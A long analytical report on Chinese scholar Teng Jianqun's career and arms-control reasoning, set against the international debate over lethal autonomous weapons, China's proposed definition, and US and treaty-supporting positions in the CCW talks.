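# Teng Jianqun on military AI and autonomous weapons

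## Teng Jianqun's career and the debate over autonomous weapons

Teng Jianqun (滕建群, born in 1962) is a Chinese specialist in arms control and US-China relations. He spent about 25 years in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and then in 2004 joined the China Institute of International Studies (CIIS), a think tank of the Chinese Foreign Ministry. He also comments on military affairs for China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster.

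Teng's views on military artificial intelligence are of interest because he has worked first in the PLA's research system and then among the scholars who discuss arms limits with foreigners. The public record of those views is thin. The fullest account of his life and work, a profile titled *滕建群* hosted by a Chinese speakers' agency, lists no book or paper with a title on AI or autonomous weapons. This is weak evidence that he never wrote on them, because the profile lists only sixteen of the more than 150 papers it credits to him. The latest of the sixteen dates from November 2012, before states began to debate autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014.

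### Career

The agency's profile should be used with some care because a user uploaded it and its figures are inconsistent. It gives the number of his academic papers as over 150 in one paragraph and over 200 in another. Shorter biographies posted by institutions that hosted Teng or published his work mostly confirm its dates.

Teng joined the navy in 1979, when he was about seventeen, and stayed until 1992, according to his biography from the Asan Institute (2012), a think tank in Seoul. During those years he took a degree in English literature at the PLA Naval Communication College. The agency's profile places him in two of the navy's three fleets, the South Sea Fleet and the North Sea Fleet.

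In 1992 he entered the graduate school of the PLA Academy of Military Sciences, the armed forces' main institute for research on strategy and doctrine, and he received a master's degree in 1995. He then worked at the academy as an assistant research fellow and rose to editor-in-chief of its journal on foreign militaries. The Asan Institute calls the journal *World Military Review* in English, though its Chinese title, 外国军事学术, means roughly "foreign military scholarship". His work was therefore to follow how other countries' armed forces thought about war, and he translated several foreign books on the subject. In 1998 and 1999 he studied in London on a British government scholarship for a second master's degree, in South Asian studies, at the School of Oriental and African Studies.

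He left the PLA in September 2004 as a colonel. Biographies disagree about how long he had served. *Dr. Teng Jianqun*, a profile from Global Zero, a campaign to eliminate nuclear weapons, dates the end of all his service, including his time at the academy, to 1992. The Carnegie Endowment's *Jianqun Teng* and the Asan Institute both give 25 years of active service up to 2004. The longer period is more plausible, since he earned his degree from the academy in 1995 and edited its journal after that. Global Zero also lists him under the heading "Military Commander", which is misleading because his biographies describe only research and editing posts.

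At CIIS he ran the Centre for Arms Control and International Security, and in 2006 he completed a doctorate in international relations at Peking University. From January to June 2010 he was a visiting scholar at Stanford University, in a project on peace and cooperation in the Asia-Pacific led by the China scholar John Lewis. *Teng Jianqun*, a page from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), says he planned to study the proposal for a world free of nuclear weapons and how it affected relations between Washington and Beijing. In 2013 he became head of the CIIS department for American studies. China-US Focus' *Teng Jianqun*, his author page on a website about bilateral relations, lists him in that post in 2016 and 2017, when he wrote there about the incoming Trump administration. The move from arms control to American studies widened his subject, and much of his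 later commentary deals with American policy in general.

Sources disagree about his current posts. By the agency's account, he has directed the Center for Diplomatic Studies at Hunan Normal University, in the southern city of Changsha, since 2019 and has been a full-time professor there since June 2023. The neighbouring Hunan University of Technology and Business also introduced him as the center's director, and as a researcher at CIIS, when it announced a lecture by him in June 2025 (HUTB, 2025). The same notice says he "currently" heads American studies at CIIS and is deputy secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). The agency lists both as past positions and says he now sits on CACDA's standing council. The most likely explanation is that the university reused an older biography. He has certainly held senior office in CACDA, but his current position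 there is uncertain.

### The standing of a Chinese think-tank scholar

The Asan Institute describes CIIS as "a think tank in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs". CIIS belongs to the ministry whose policies its researchers study, whereas American think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment are private bodies, and people move between them and the government when administrations change. Senior CIIS staff have come from the diplomatic service and gone back to it. The World Economic Forum's *Su Ge*, for example, profiles a past president of the institute who joined as a vice-president in 2000, served from 2003 as minister counsellor at the embassy in Washington, and was later ambassador to Suriname and to Iceland.

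CACDA is less closely tied to the state. It describes itself as a nonprofit, nongovernmental organisation, founded in Beijing in August 2001. Since 2005 it has had consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which lets it take part in some UN proceedings. But its leaders have included former officials such as Li Hong, a secretary-general who, according to the Asan Institute, had earlier worked at the Foreign Ministry and been China's deputy representative to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

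A CIIS researcher's remarks on a CCTV panel are still not statements of policy, even though the Foreign Ministry owns the institute and the state owns the channel. The Chinese government states its positions on weapons through ministry spokespeople, white papers and the documents that its delegations submit to international meetings. On 11 March 2026, for example, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin spoke for the Defence Ministry when he answered a reporter's question about the American military's use of AI. Tencent News carried the exchange in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*.

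Teng's views are easy to confuse with Beijing's position, partly because of how Chinese commentators talk. In an interview about Taiwan with the outlet Capital News, which MEMRI's *Chinese Academic Teng Jianqun* translates, Teng said that "we will make our judgment based on the actual situations". By "we" he meant China. He was speaking as a researcher with no authority over that decision, but a foreign reader could take the sentence for an announcement from Beijing.

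People in this field do sometimes depart from the official line. At an event for CACDA's twentieth anniversary in September 2021, Sha Zukang, who had been China's chief negotiator for the treaty banning nuclear tests, proposed changes to the country's nuclear policy. The newsletter Pekingnology published the speech in English as *Senior ex-diplomat suggests fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy*. But Sha was a retired ambassador, and a researcher on the staff of a ministry institute probably has less freedom to disagree. Teng's public comments are therefore likely to stay close to official policy on large matters. Where he hasn't commented, it would be a mistake to assume that he shares the official position, especially on autonomous weapons, a technical subject on which positions can differ over a single word.

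The same caution applies to what his institutions publish. In July 2019 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications*, a discussion paper for a workshop organised by two American research centres and the UN's disarmament office. The paper appeared under the association's name alone. It is good evidence of how Chinese arms-control specialists framed the subject at the time, but no evidence of what Teng himself thought.

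### What makes a weapon autonomous

The most widely used definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva-based organisation that promotes the laws of war. Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. The Red Cross calls selection and attack the weapon's "critical functions". Selection includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target; attack includes any use of force to damage, disable or destroy it.

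Someone launches the weapon or switches it on, and its sensors collect data from the surroundings, such as heat, shapes or radio signals. A program compares the data with a stored description of a target, for instance the emissions of an air-defence radar, and a match triggers the strike. The person who launched or activated the weapon knows what kind of object it will hit, and roughly where and for how long it will search, but not which particular object it will hit or when. The legal and moral argument is largely about this gap in knowledge, because the laws of war require people to judge whether a given target is military and whether an attack on it would do excessive harm to civilians.

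A remotely piloted drone has no such gap. It may take off, hold its course and land by itself, but a crew watches the video feed and decides what to strike and when. Flight control is not a critical function, so an aircraft with a very capable autopilot can fall outside the definition. Because the definition does not mention AI, it can also cover a device as crude as a landmine, which "selects" whoever steps on it. CACDA saw the difficulty and asked in its paper for a definition that would clarify how mines, unmanned aircraft and missiles differ in their autonomy.

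Militaries have for years used autonomous modes to defend against missiles and rockets, because people may react too slowly. CACDA counts the American Aegis system, Israel's Iron Dome and Russia's Afghanit among weapons that can identify, lock on to and strike targets autonomously, and adds that they usually do so only as a last resort. Such systems mostly fire at incoming munitions. Much of the current debate concerns weapons that would search for vehicles or people over wide areas where civilians are present, using software whose choices are hard to predict.

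AI that advises commanders is a separate matter. It sorts intelligence, predicts how a battle may go, or recommends targets, and an officer then gives the order. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association divides military AI into two broad uses, improving weapons and helping with decisions, though it includes in the second group machines that make decisions by themselves. *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), a glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), makes a similar distinction. It defines a weapon as a device for attack or defence that directly kills enemy personnel or destroys facilities, and uses a broader term, "weapons and equipment", to cover the related technical gear that forces also need. By that definition, a program that only recommends targets would seem to be equipment, not a weapon. The distinction is less firm in practice, because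 an officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds, with no time to check them, formally makes the decision but may have little influence over it.

Chinese terminology complicates reading Teng and his colleagues. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, distinguishes "autonomous" (自主), "intelligentized" (智能化) and "unmanned" (无人). She finds that Chinese developers have built the weapons they advertise as autonomous or intelligentized on existing strengths in unmanned systems and missiles. The labels therefore overlap in practice but differ in meaning. An unmanned aircraft may have a pilot on the ground, and an "intelligentized" force may use AI mainly for planning. A Chinese commentator who discusses either is not necessarily discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the diplomatic term for weapons that select and attack targets without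 further human intervention.

### The treaty talks and the consensus rule

Diplomats have discussed LAWS since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Most of its prohibitions are in attached protocols, which cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state can join some protocols and not others. Campaigners often cite the laser protocol, agreed in 1995, as a precedent because it banned a weapon before any army had used it widely.

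In 2016 the member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the discussion. Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of national delegations, which outside organisations may attend. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023), in *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, a study of the coalitions in these talks, report that delegations have come to understand the subject better but still disagree widely on how to define LAWS and on how much human control over the use of force is necessary and in what form. The definition matters because a state that defines LAWS narrowly, as China does, can support a ban that leaves most weapons under development untouched.

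The group works by consensus, so a text passes unless a state formally objects. The rule also applies to procedure: in March 2022 Russia withheld its agreement to the agenda, and the session had to begin as an informal discussion. More often, the rule affects drafting. A chair who knows that one delegation will reject a paragraph softens or removes it, so the final text tends towards what the most reluctant state will accept. The group's best-known product is a set of eleven non-binding guiding principles from 2019, which affirm that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2023 the member states asked the group to draw up, again by consensus, elements of a possible "instrument" in time for a review conference in 2026. They did not decide beforehand whether it would be a treaty.

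Defenders of the rule argue that limits on a weapon achieve little unless the countries that build it take part, and that those countries attend because nobody can outvote them. Critics reply that the same countries can use the rule to delay limits indefinitely. States frustrated with the CCW have negotiated treaties outside it before. After a review conference in 1996 restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them, a group of governments negotiated a full ban, which they signed in Ottawa in 1997, and others did much the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Most states joined the mine ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and they are also among the leading developers of military AI.

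## Teng's arms-control reasoning and the risks of military AI

General web and news searches found no article, interview or broadcast in which Teng discusses military AI, drones or autonomous weapons, but he may have done so. The speakers' agency's profile, *滕建群*, credits him with more than 50 newspaper commentaries (the lower figure it gives) but lists none of them, and his television appearances are even harder to trace. His known work on arms limits concerns nuclear weapons and weapons in space. It gives some idea of how he reasons about a new weapon and how far that reasoning would apply to AI.

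### Teng's subjects

During his years at the Academy of Military Sciences, Teng mostly explained American military thinking to Chinese readers. The agency's list includes his translations of two books, one on the American forces' plans for 2020 and one on "shock and awe", the doctrine of breaking an enemy's will with a sudden display of overwhelming force. He also wrote an article on the doctrine in 2003. The title closest to military computing is 论集中信息 ("On Concentrating Information"), from 2004. Given the date, it is probably about networked forces rather than machines that choose targets.

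At CIIS he turned to arms control and wrote repeatedly about how open armed forces should be with one another. He published on China's confidence-building measures in 2008, on its military transparency in 2009 and on Japan's defence transparency in 2012. In 2010 he wrote for a Hong Kong journal on deterrence, transparency and disarmament as the three difficulties in nuclear relations between China and the United States. He was also one of the chief editors of seven editions of an arms-control yearbook, from 2004 to 2010. The titles of these works do not show what he concluded.

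One article on the agency's list, Zhang (2006), *Space Weaponization and Space Security*, is almost certainly not Teng's. Harvard's Belfer Center lists Hui Zhang as the author of the article, which appeared in the journal *China Security*. An essay on a personal blog, alianoelle (2007), *Riding a Tiger*, cites Zhang and Teng separately and with different page numbers, so Teng seems to have published another article on space that year. Whoever compiled the list probably confused the two. As a result, a reader who trusted the list would attribute Zhang's full argument about arms races to Teng. According to the essay, Zhang wrote that China's first choice was an agreement to stop any country from putting weapons in space. If that failed, Zhang expected China to build weapons that could attack satellites, and an arms race to follow.

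### His arguments about space and nuclear weapons

The blog essay is a weak source that even mistakes Teng's given name for his surname, but it quotes two sentences from his 2006 article. The first is "Whoever controls outer space will also control the Earth." The essay prints it alone as an epigraph, so Teng may have believed it or may have been describing how American planners think. In either case, the belief gives a motive for an arms race, because a state that expects a rival to control space and so gain an advantage everywhere else has good reason to take control first.

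Teng wrote that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect thirty years after the first use of nuclear weapons and that "its effectiveness has been severely weakened as a result". The interval was actually twenty-five years, from 1945 to 1970, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. By 1970 five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty had to allow their arsenals while requiring other members to forgo nuclear weapons. The natural reading, which alianoelle shares, is that Teng was urging a binding agreement on space before the same thing happened there. China and Russia had proposed such an agreement at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 2002, and the United States had answered that it saw no need for one.

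This argument is somewhat awkward for a Chinese scholar. China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, so a non-proliferation treaty that came ten years earlier would have left it among the countries without one. Early limits tend to suit whichever country is behind at the time. According to the essay, critics of the Chinese proposal on space saw it as an attempt to tie down a stronger rival while China caught up. The United States had done something similar, developing an anti-satellite missile for its F-15 fighter while it pressed Moscow for a ban. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. The essay's author thought the test was meant to frighten Washington into negotiating. If so, the method had a serious drawback, because China now also had a tested weapon to give up.

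Teng (2011), in a chapter for a volume on nuclear security and the Korean peninsula, noted that nuclear technology has both military and civilian uses and that China developed the military uses first. Teng (2016), in *China's Nuclear Deterrence in the Asian and Global Contexts*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, traced Chinese thinking on deterrence to the country's classical military thought and expected that tradition to keep driving both theory and practice. This account of armament differs from the one in the sentence about controlling space. If strategic tradition decides how a country arms itself, a new technology will change less than its enthusiasts expect, and a rival who judges only by capabilities will misread the country's plans.

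It is harder to establish from Teng's own words how much openness he thought a weaker power owes. Chinese officials have long held that the states with the largest nuclear arsenals should cut them first. They also argue that China can be open about its intentions, above all its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, while keeping the number and location of its weapons secret, because an enemy who can find a small force can destroy it before it is used. Given his employer, Teng probably started from this position, but the titles of his articles do not show whether he wanted to change any part of it, or whether he generally preferred treaties to voluntary steps. In his remark about the Non-Proliferation Treaty he favoured making law early, at least for space, and he took voluntary measures seriously enough to study them in his 2008 article.

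### The dangers CACDA described in 2019

CACDA's 2019 workshop paper, the nearest text on military AI from Teng's own circle, strongly emphasizes speed. Its example is a simulated air battle from 2016 in which Alpha, a University of Cincinnati program, flew an F-15 against a human pilot in an F-22 and won because it could react 250 times faster than a person. A simulator may give a program far cleaner information than a real battle, so the result shows more about reaction time than about fighting ability.

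CACDA argued that people already have to rely on autonomous systems in parts of cyber and electronic warfare. It expected hypersonic missiles and drone swarms to bring on "flash wars", in which machines fight each other because people are too slow to take part. Each side would then have to hand over decisions because the other had done so, and neither might have time to stop a clash that began by mistake. Yet in the same paper CACDA maintained that soldiers remain the ultimate decision makers, and said the biggest challenge in developing such systems is ensuring that a person can take over at any moment. It is difficult to see how soldiers could keep that role in a fight that is over in seconds. CACDA left open, as a question for lawyers, whether a commander should switch on a machine merely because it responds faster than a person.

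The paper also predicts an "algorithm race" like the nuclear race of the Cold War. Its evidence is thin, mostly the national AI strategies that Canada, Japan, Finland, China and others published in 2017 and 2018. According to the description CACDA itself quotes, those strategies dealt with research, education, data and ethics. A country can compete for engineers without arming against anyone, so military budgets and doctrine would have been better evidence.

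CACDA also asked whether the manufacturer or the user should be held responsible for the damage an AI weapon does, and whether a state is responsible when its weapon violates another state's sovereignty. It raised the question of human dignity but did not explain how a machine's decision to kill violates the victim's dignity in a way that a soldier's decision does not. It cited Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had counted more than forty sets of principles for AI and found that none covered more than 65 percent of what the others proposed. Zeng thought a single worldwide code would be difficult and unnecessary, and preferred that countries coordinate their separate standards.

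CACDA differs most sharply from Teng on the order in which weapons and rules arrive. It expected that, as with nuclear weapons, "norms will likely follow technology, with law materializing still later". In 2006 Teng had blamed that delay for the weakness of the nuclear treaty. CACDA called a legal framework for military AI urgent, but it still planned for rules to come after the technology, which Teng wanted to avoid.

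### Chinese analysts on nuclear deterrence and accidental war

CACDA said very little about strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear powers have little incentive to strike first or enter an arms race. Other Chinese scholars have discussed it but disagree with one another.

Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, described current AI as a tool for processing data by clear rules, and traced its effects through three levels of a military force. Individual units become more capable, and unmanned ones become cheaper. Those units can form loose networks that survive the loss of any one part. The whole force then moves faster through the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Jia and Wang concluded that this strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers, leaves nuclear deterrence intact and so helps preserve a fragile balance between them.

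The weak point is the separation between conventional and nuclear forces. A nuclear power deters attack because some of its missiles would survive to strike back, and many of those missiles rely on concealment. Cheap unmanned vehicles and faster analysis of sensor data could help an enemy locate mobile launchers or submarines. Such an improvement in conventional forces would threaten the nuclear balance even if nobody built another warhead.

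Liu and Li (2024), in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, reached the opposite conclusion by different reasoning. They argued that AI is hard to trace and spreads easily, and that both qualities weaken nuclear deterrence. A threat to retaliate works only if the victim knows whom to retaliate against. The argument is persuasive for an attack on command networks by an unidentified program, but less so for a missile attack, because early-warning satellites can detect a launch and show where it came from. Liu and Li also argued that the American turn to AI would push other countries into similar changes and intensify competition among the great powers. They advised China to watch these developments closely and prepare, as a competitor in an arms race would.

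In *俄罗斯人工智能军事化的新进展、动因及安全影响*, Wu (2025) gave a Chinese account of the same dangers in Russia's case. Wu found that Russia's military use of AI deepens its arms race with the United States and NATO and raises the risk of accidental war between them. Wu also thought it could turn war from a last resort into an early or even a first choice, and make it harder to say who is responsible for starting or joining one. Wu explained Russia's programme partly as a defensive response to threats on its borders and to the efforts of other leading military powers, which means each side can cite the other to justify its own efforts. CACDA had raised the questions of racing and responsibility in general terms six years earlier, and Wu tied them to a particular rivalry during a war.

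Chinese military writing often treats the competition in military AI as something to win. Yuan (2026), in a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, cites a 2022 *PLA Daily* article on the contest for the "commanding heights" of future warfare, and a 2024 study by Guo Cuiping and Liu Meijun on how military AI reshapes the balance between attack and defence. That balance affects arms racing because when attack has the advantage, waiting is dangerous and even a cautious state has reason to arm. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, the American researchers Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) identify integration as the key to the PLA's goals for "intelligentized" warfare. If they are right, algorithms alone would be a poor measure of military strength, because an army could have excellent software and fail to integrate it with the rest of its forces.

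The language of risk management has also become more common. On 1 July 2026 Tsinghua University held a seminar on the "risk management and governance" of military AI, which CISS (2026) announced as part of its work on international security. Attendees included researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences, where Teng once worked, and scholars from civilian universities and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

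### From warheads to software

Teng's arguments about nuclear weapons and space apply only partly to AI. This comparison is the report's own analysis, and Teng has not made it in any known work.

His point about timing is sound, because armed forces rarely agree to give up a weapon once they have built industries and doctrines around it. But it is harder to apply to autonomous weapons, which, unlike nuclear weapons, have no date of first use. Autonomy developed gradually through mines, missile defences and drones, and states still disagree about which of these count. They can't time a general ban to come before the first use if they don't agree on whether it has already happened. They could still set early limits in narrower cases, as they did for blinding lasers. Candidates include a rule that no program may decide to launch a nuclear weapon and a ban on machines that hunt people in cities.

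The argument from control depends on how long a lead in AI lasts. CACDA cited the view of Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, that a technological lead would quickly become an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield. If she is right, AI resembles space as Teng described it, and states will race for control. CACDA also reported that AI is commonly compared to electricity, which no country controls or could be forbidden to use. The comparison with electricity fits software better over the long run, because programs can be copied and research is often public. But a short lead could still decide a short war, and fear of that may be enough to keep a race going.

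Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses, but these developed in a different order. In Teng's account, China built nuclear weapons first and turned to civilian uses afterwards. Much of today's AI began in universities and companies and reached armed forces later, so limits on it would affect a large civilian industry, most of which has nothing to do with weapons.

The case for letting a weaker power keep its secrets also changes with military AI. A small nuclear force stays hidden to survive. An army hides its targeting software because an enemy who understood it could copy it or learn to deceive it, and this reason applies equally to the stronger side. It is also unclear who should go first, because governments can compare nuclear arsenals by counting warheads but have no similar count for AI.

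### Checking compliance

Nuclear inspectors look for things that are large, rare or radioactive. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missile silos and submarines, and later let inspectors visit bases. Space weapons are harder to classify because most satellites have both military and civilian uses, but an anti-satellite test such as China's in 2007 leaves wreckage in orbit that other countries can track.

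An autonomous weapon may look exactly like one with a human operator. The difference can lie in the software, and an update can remove the operator's role after an inspection. Inspectors could not rely on reading the code, because a government could show them one version and use another. The behaviour of a neural network, a program that learns from examples, is also hard to predict from its code. Few armed forces would let a rival study the software that selects their targets.

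Some checks remain possible. Governments could keep secure records of who authorised each strike and open them to investigators after a suspected violation, though this would require the suspected state to cooperate. They could also limit things that inspectors can measure, such as the number of armed drones or their range. Such limits would restrict what an autonomous force could do without requiring proof of how it chose its targets.

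In 2019, CACDA quoted Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who thought arms control for AI was still in its infancy because the advantages of AI weapons were likely to be large and monitoring would be a persistent problem. CACDA itself thought an agreement on algorithms was unlikely because of the state of relations between the major powers. If that is the main obstacle, better inspection methods would help only after relations had improved.

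A treaty with poor verification can still be useful, but verification matters more when the temptation to cheat is strong. The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system either but has fared much better, probably because armies saw little to gain from those weapons. Autonomous weapons could offer speed and lower costs, so a treaty limiting them seems more likely to be violated, as the biological weapons convention was.

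Confidence-building measures, the subject of Teng's 2008 article, avoid part of the problem because they concern conduct the other side can see. Two navies could agree on how their unmanned vessels behave when they meet, or give notice of large drone exercises, without revealing any code. CACDA recommended broadly similar measures, along with self-restraint and discussion of possible scenarios. But governments can abandon such measures when they are most needed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary.

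UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, nevertheless recommended in a lecture at Tsinghua University that governments and industry start with practical talks. Yang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Geiss considered a major global convention unlikely in the short term. Geiss was also concerned that the nuclear powers were talking too little about nuclear weapons while AI unsettled relations between them.

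## Bans versus norms in the Chinese and Western positions

Governments disagree about whether limits on autonomous weapons should be legally binding, and whether they should cover development and production as well as use. China supports a binding ban in principle, but only on an extreme kind of weapon. The United States prefers existing law and voluntary commitments. The Red Cross, campaigners and some European states want a treaty.

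### China's papers and statements

In December 2016 China told other CCW members that it supported a binding protocol on LAWS, modelled on the one that banned blinding lasers. Its paper for the April 2018 session of the GGE left this out and asked only for "full consideration" of how general legal norms apply. A few days later, on 13 April, its delegation announced that it wanted a protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) traces these changes. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, records that when campaigners asked what the ban would cover, the delegation said it would not extend to development or production. The campaign added China, with an asterisk, to its list of 26 countries in favour of a ban.

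A ban on use alone is weak because countries can still build and stockpile the weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their manufacture, and several powers kept large stocks for decades. Under China's 2018 proposal, a country could likewise build autonomous weapons and hold them ready in case an enemy broke the ban first. China exempted development on the grounds that the talks should not hold back AI technology.

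The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), the next major document, dates from December 2021 and covers military AI in general. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, called it his country's first proposal on regulating military AI, Xinhua (2021) reported. In it, China asked countries not to seek "absolute military advantage", to keep weapons under human control and to try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. China also called for "self-restraint" in research and development. This went further than the 2018 proposal, which did not cover development, but China left each government to judge its own restraint and did not propose to ban any weapon.

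China returned to the idea of a ban in July 2022, when its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate killing and evolution. China suggested a legal instrument to prohibit weapons with all five, again citing the laser protocol. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous if they always remain under human control, can be suspended at any time and comply with the laws of war. Each country would choose its own measures for these. China warned that broader prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence and suggested that states might write ethical norms first.

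China first offered the five characteristics in April 2018 as the definition of LAWS, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 3*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Under that definition, a weapon that lacked any one of the characteristics was not a LAWS. The 2022 version does provide for some regulation of less extreme weapons.

China's more recent statements are less specific. In a paper for the CCW's annual meeting, China (2025) called the convention the most appropriate forum for LAWS and stressed consensus, but didn't mention a ban. The paper dealt with the whole convention, including mine clearance, so the omission may mean little. In the March 2026 exchange that Tencent News carried, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticised American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. He said all relevant weapon systems must be under human control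 and warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies.

Meng Xiangqing, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University, went further on 30 May at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore. He said China opposed both developing and using lethal intelligent weapons that people cannot control, and supported a binding agreement "when conditions are ripe". 郭 and 苏 (2026) reported the remarks in *解放军专家学者代表团团长谈AI发展* for the newspaper *Global Times*. As policy, this would extend China's objection from use to development. But Meng was leading a delegation of experts and scholars, and opposing the development of a weapon does not amount to proposing a ban on it. He also did not specify the conditions for a binding agreement.

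### A loitering munition that can be recalled

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose an officer sends one to spend an hour searching a valley for air-defence radars. Its software picks a radar and attacks without the officer's approval, but the officer can call the weapon back until the last few seconds. Israel's Harpy is roughly this type of weapon. CRS, the research service of the US Congress, notes that the Harpy's manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous and that Israel has exported it to several countries, including China.

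China's tests give the following results.

| Test in China's 2022 paper | What the weapon must be like to meet it | The munition |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries a sufficient lethal charge | Meets the test |
| Autonomy | People neither intervene nor have control at any point in the task | Probably fails, because the officer keeps control through recall |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Fails, because the officer can recall it |
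| Indiscriminate killing | It kills "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | Fails, because it looks only for radars |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Fails, because its software stays fixed |

The munition meets one test, or two if an officer who only watches is not exercising control. China's ban would not cover it, and it would probably be an acceptable weapon as long as it can be recalled. If an enemy jams the radio link, however, nobody can suspend it, so it no longer fits the acceptable category. It does not fit the unacceptable category either, because it does not learn or kill indiscriminately. China's paper has no clear rule for a weapon that falls between the two. This gap matters because jamming is common in war and is one of the main reasons for giving a weapon autonomy.

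Under the Red Cross definition, the munition is autonomous even if the officer can recall it, because it selects and attacks a target without anyone having to act. The Red Cross wants to ban only autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and to restrict the rest. Its proposal would allow a predictable munition that targets radars, within limits on area and time, but would ban the same aircraft if its software searched for people.

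The Pentagon also calls such a weapon autonomous. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override them. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, and the design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not ban the munition, and the American government can change the directive unilaterally.

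China is therefore alone among the three in treating the ability to stop a weapon as a reason to exclude it from the category that matters most. In September 2026, the GGE described LAWS as weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excluded cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide the specific target and the timing. The officer in the example decides neither, so the munition would count as LAWS. The group, by contrast with China, treated the ability to deactivate a weapon as a precaution that states should take where feasible. The group works by consensus, so China must have let this text pass.

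### The American case for existing law

The United States has long resisted drafting that could lead to a treaty. Its 2017 paper *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* asked the GGE to identify characteristics of these weapons rather than negotiate a definition. In April 2018, five countries explicitly rejected negotiations on new law: the United States, Britain, France, Israel and Russia.

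In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology changes, and that countries could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed to finish a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the CCW's next review conference in 2031. The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises the paper.

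The point about revision is good, because a treaty that describes today's software could soon be out of date, but a government can abandon a voluntary text as easily as revise it. The claim that existing law is enough is partly right, since the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. But they do not specify how long a machine may search, over how large an area or for what kinds of target, so two armies could follow very different practices and both claim to obey them.

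American support for voluntary rules also has limits. The United States, like China, declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty want specific prohibitions because general principles leave much to interpretation. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a binding instrument in August 2026 (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to negotiate one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

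Campaigners also worry that a loosely worded text could weaken existing law. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to a draft passage that presented certain safeguards as additions to states' legal obligations. Readers could have taken one of these safeguards, the legal review of new weapons, to be voluntary, although Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires it of many states.

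Europe is divided, and some of its governments have changed sides. In 2018 Wareham listed Belgium among about a dozen states that opposed new law. By September 2025 Belgium had joined Austria and 40 other states in declaring that they were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. In November 2026 Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed drafting a protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining disputes during negotiations instead of discussing them all again.

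In 2023, Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su described the dispute over human control as one between developed countries, led by the United States, and a coalition of thirteen developing states. That description no longer fits well, because several European governments support a treaty and Russia sides with the United States.

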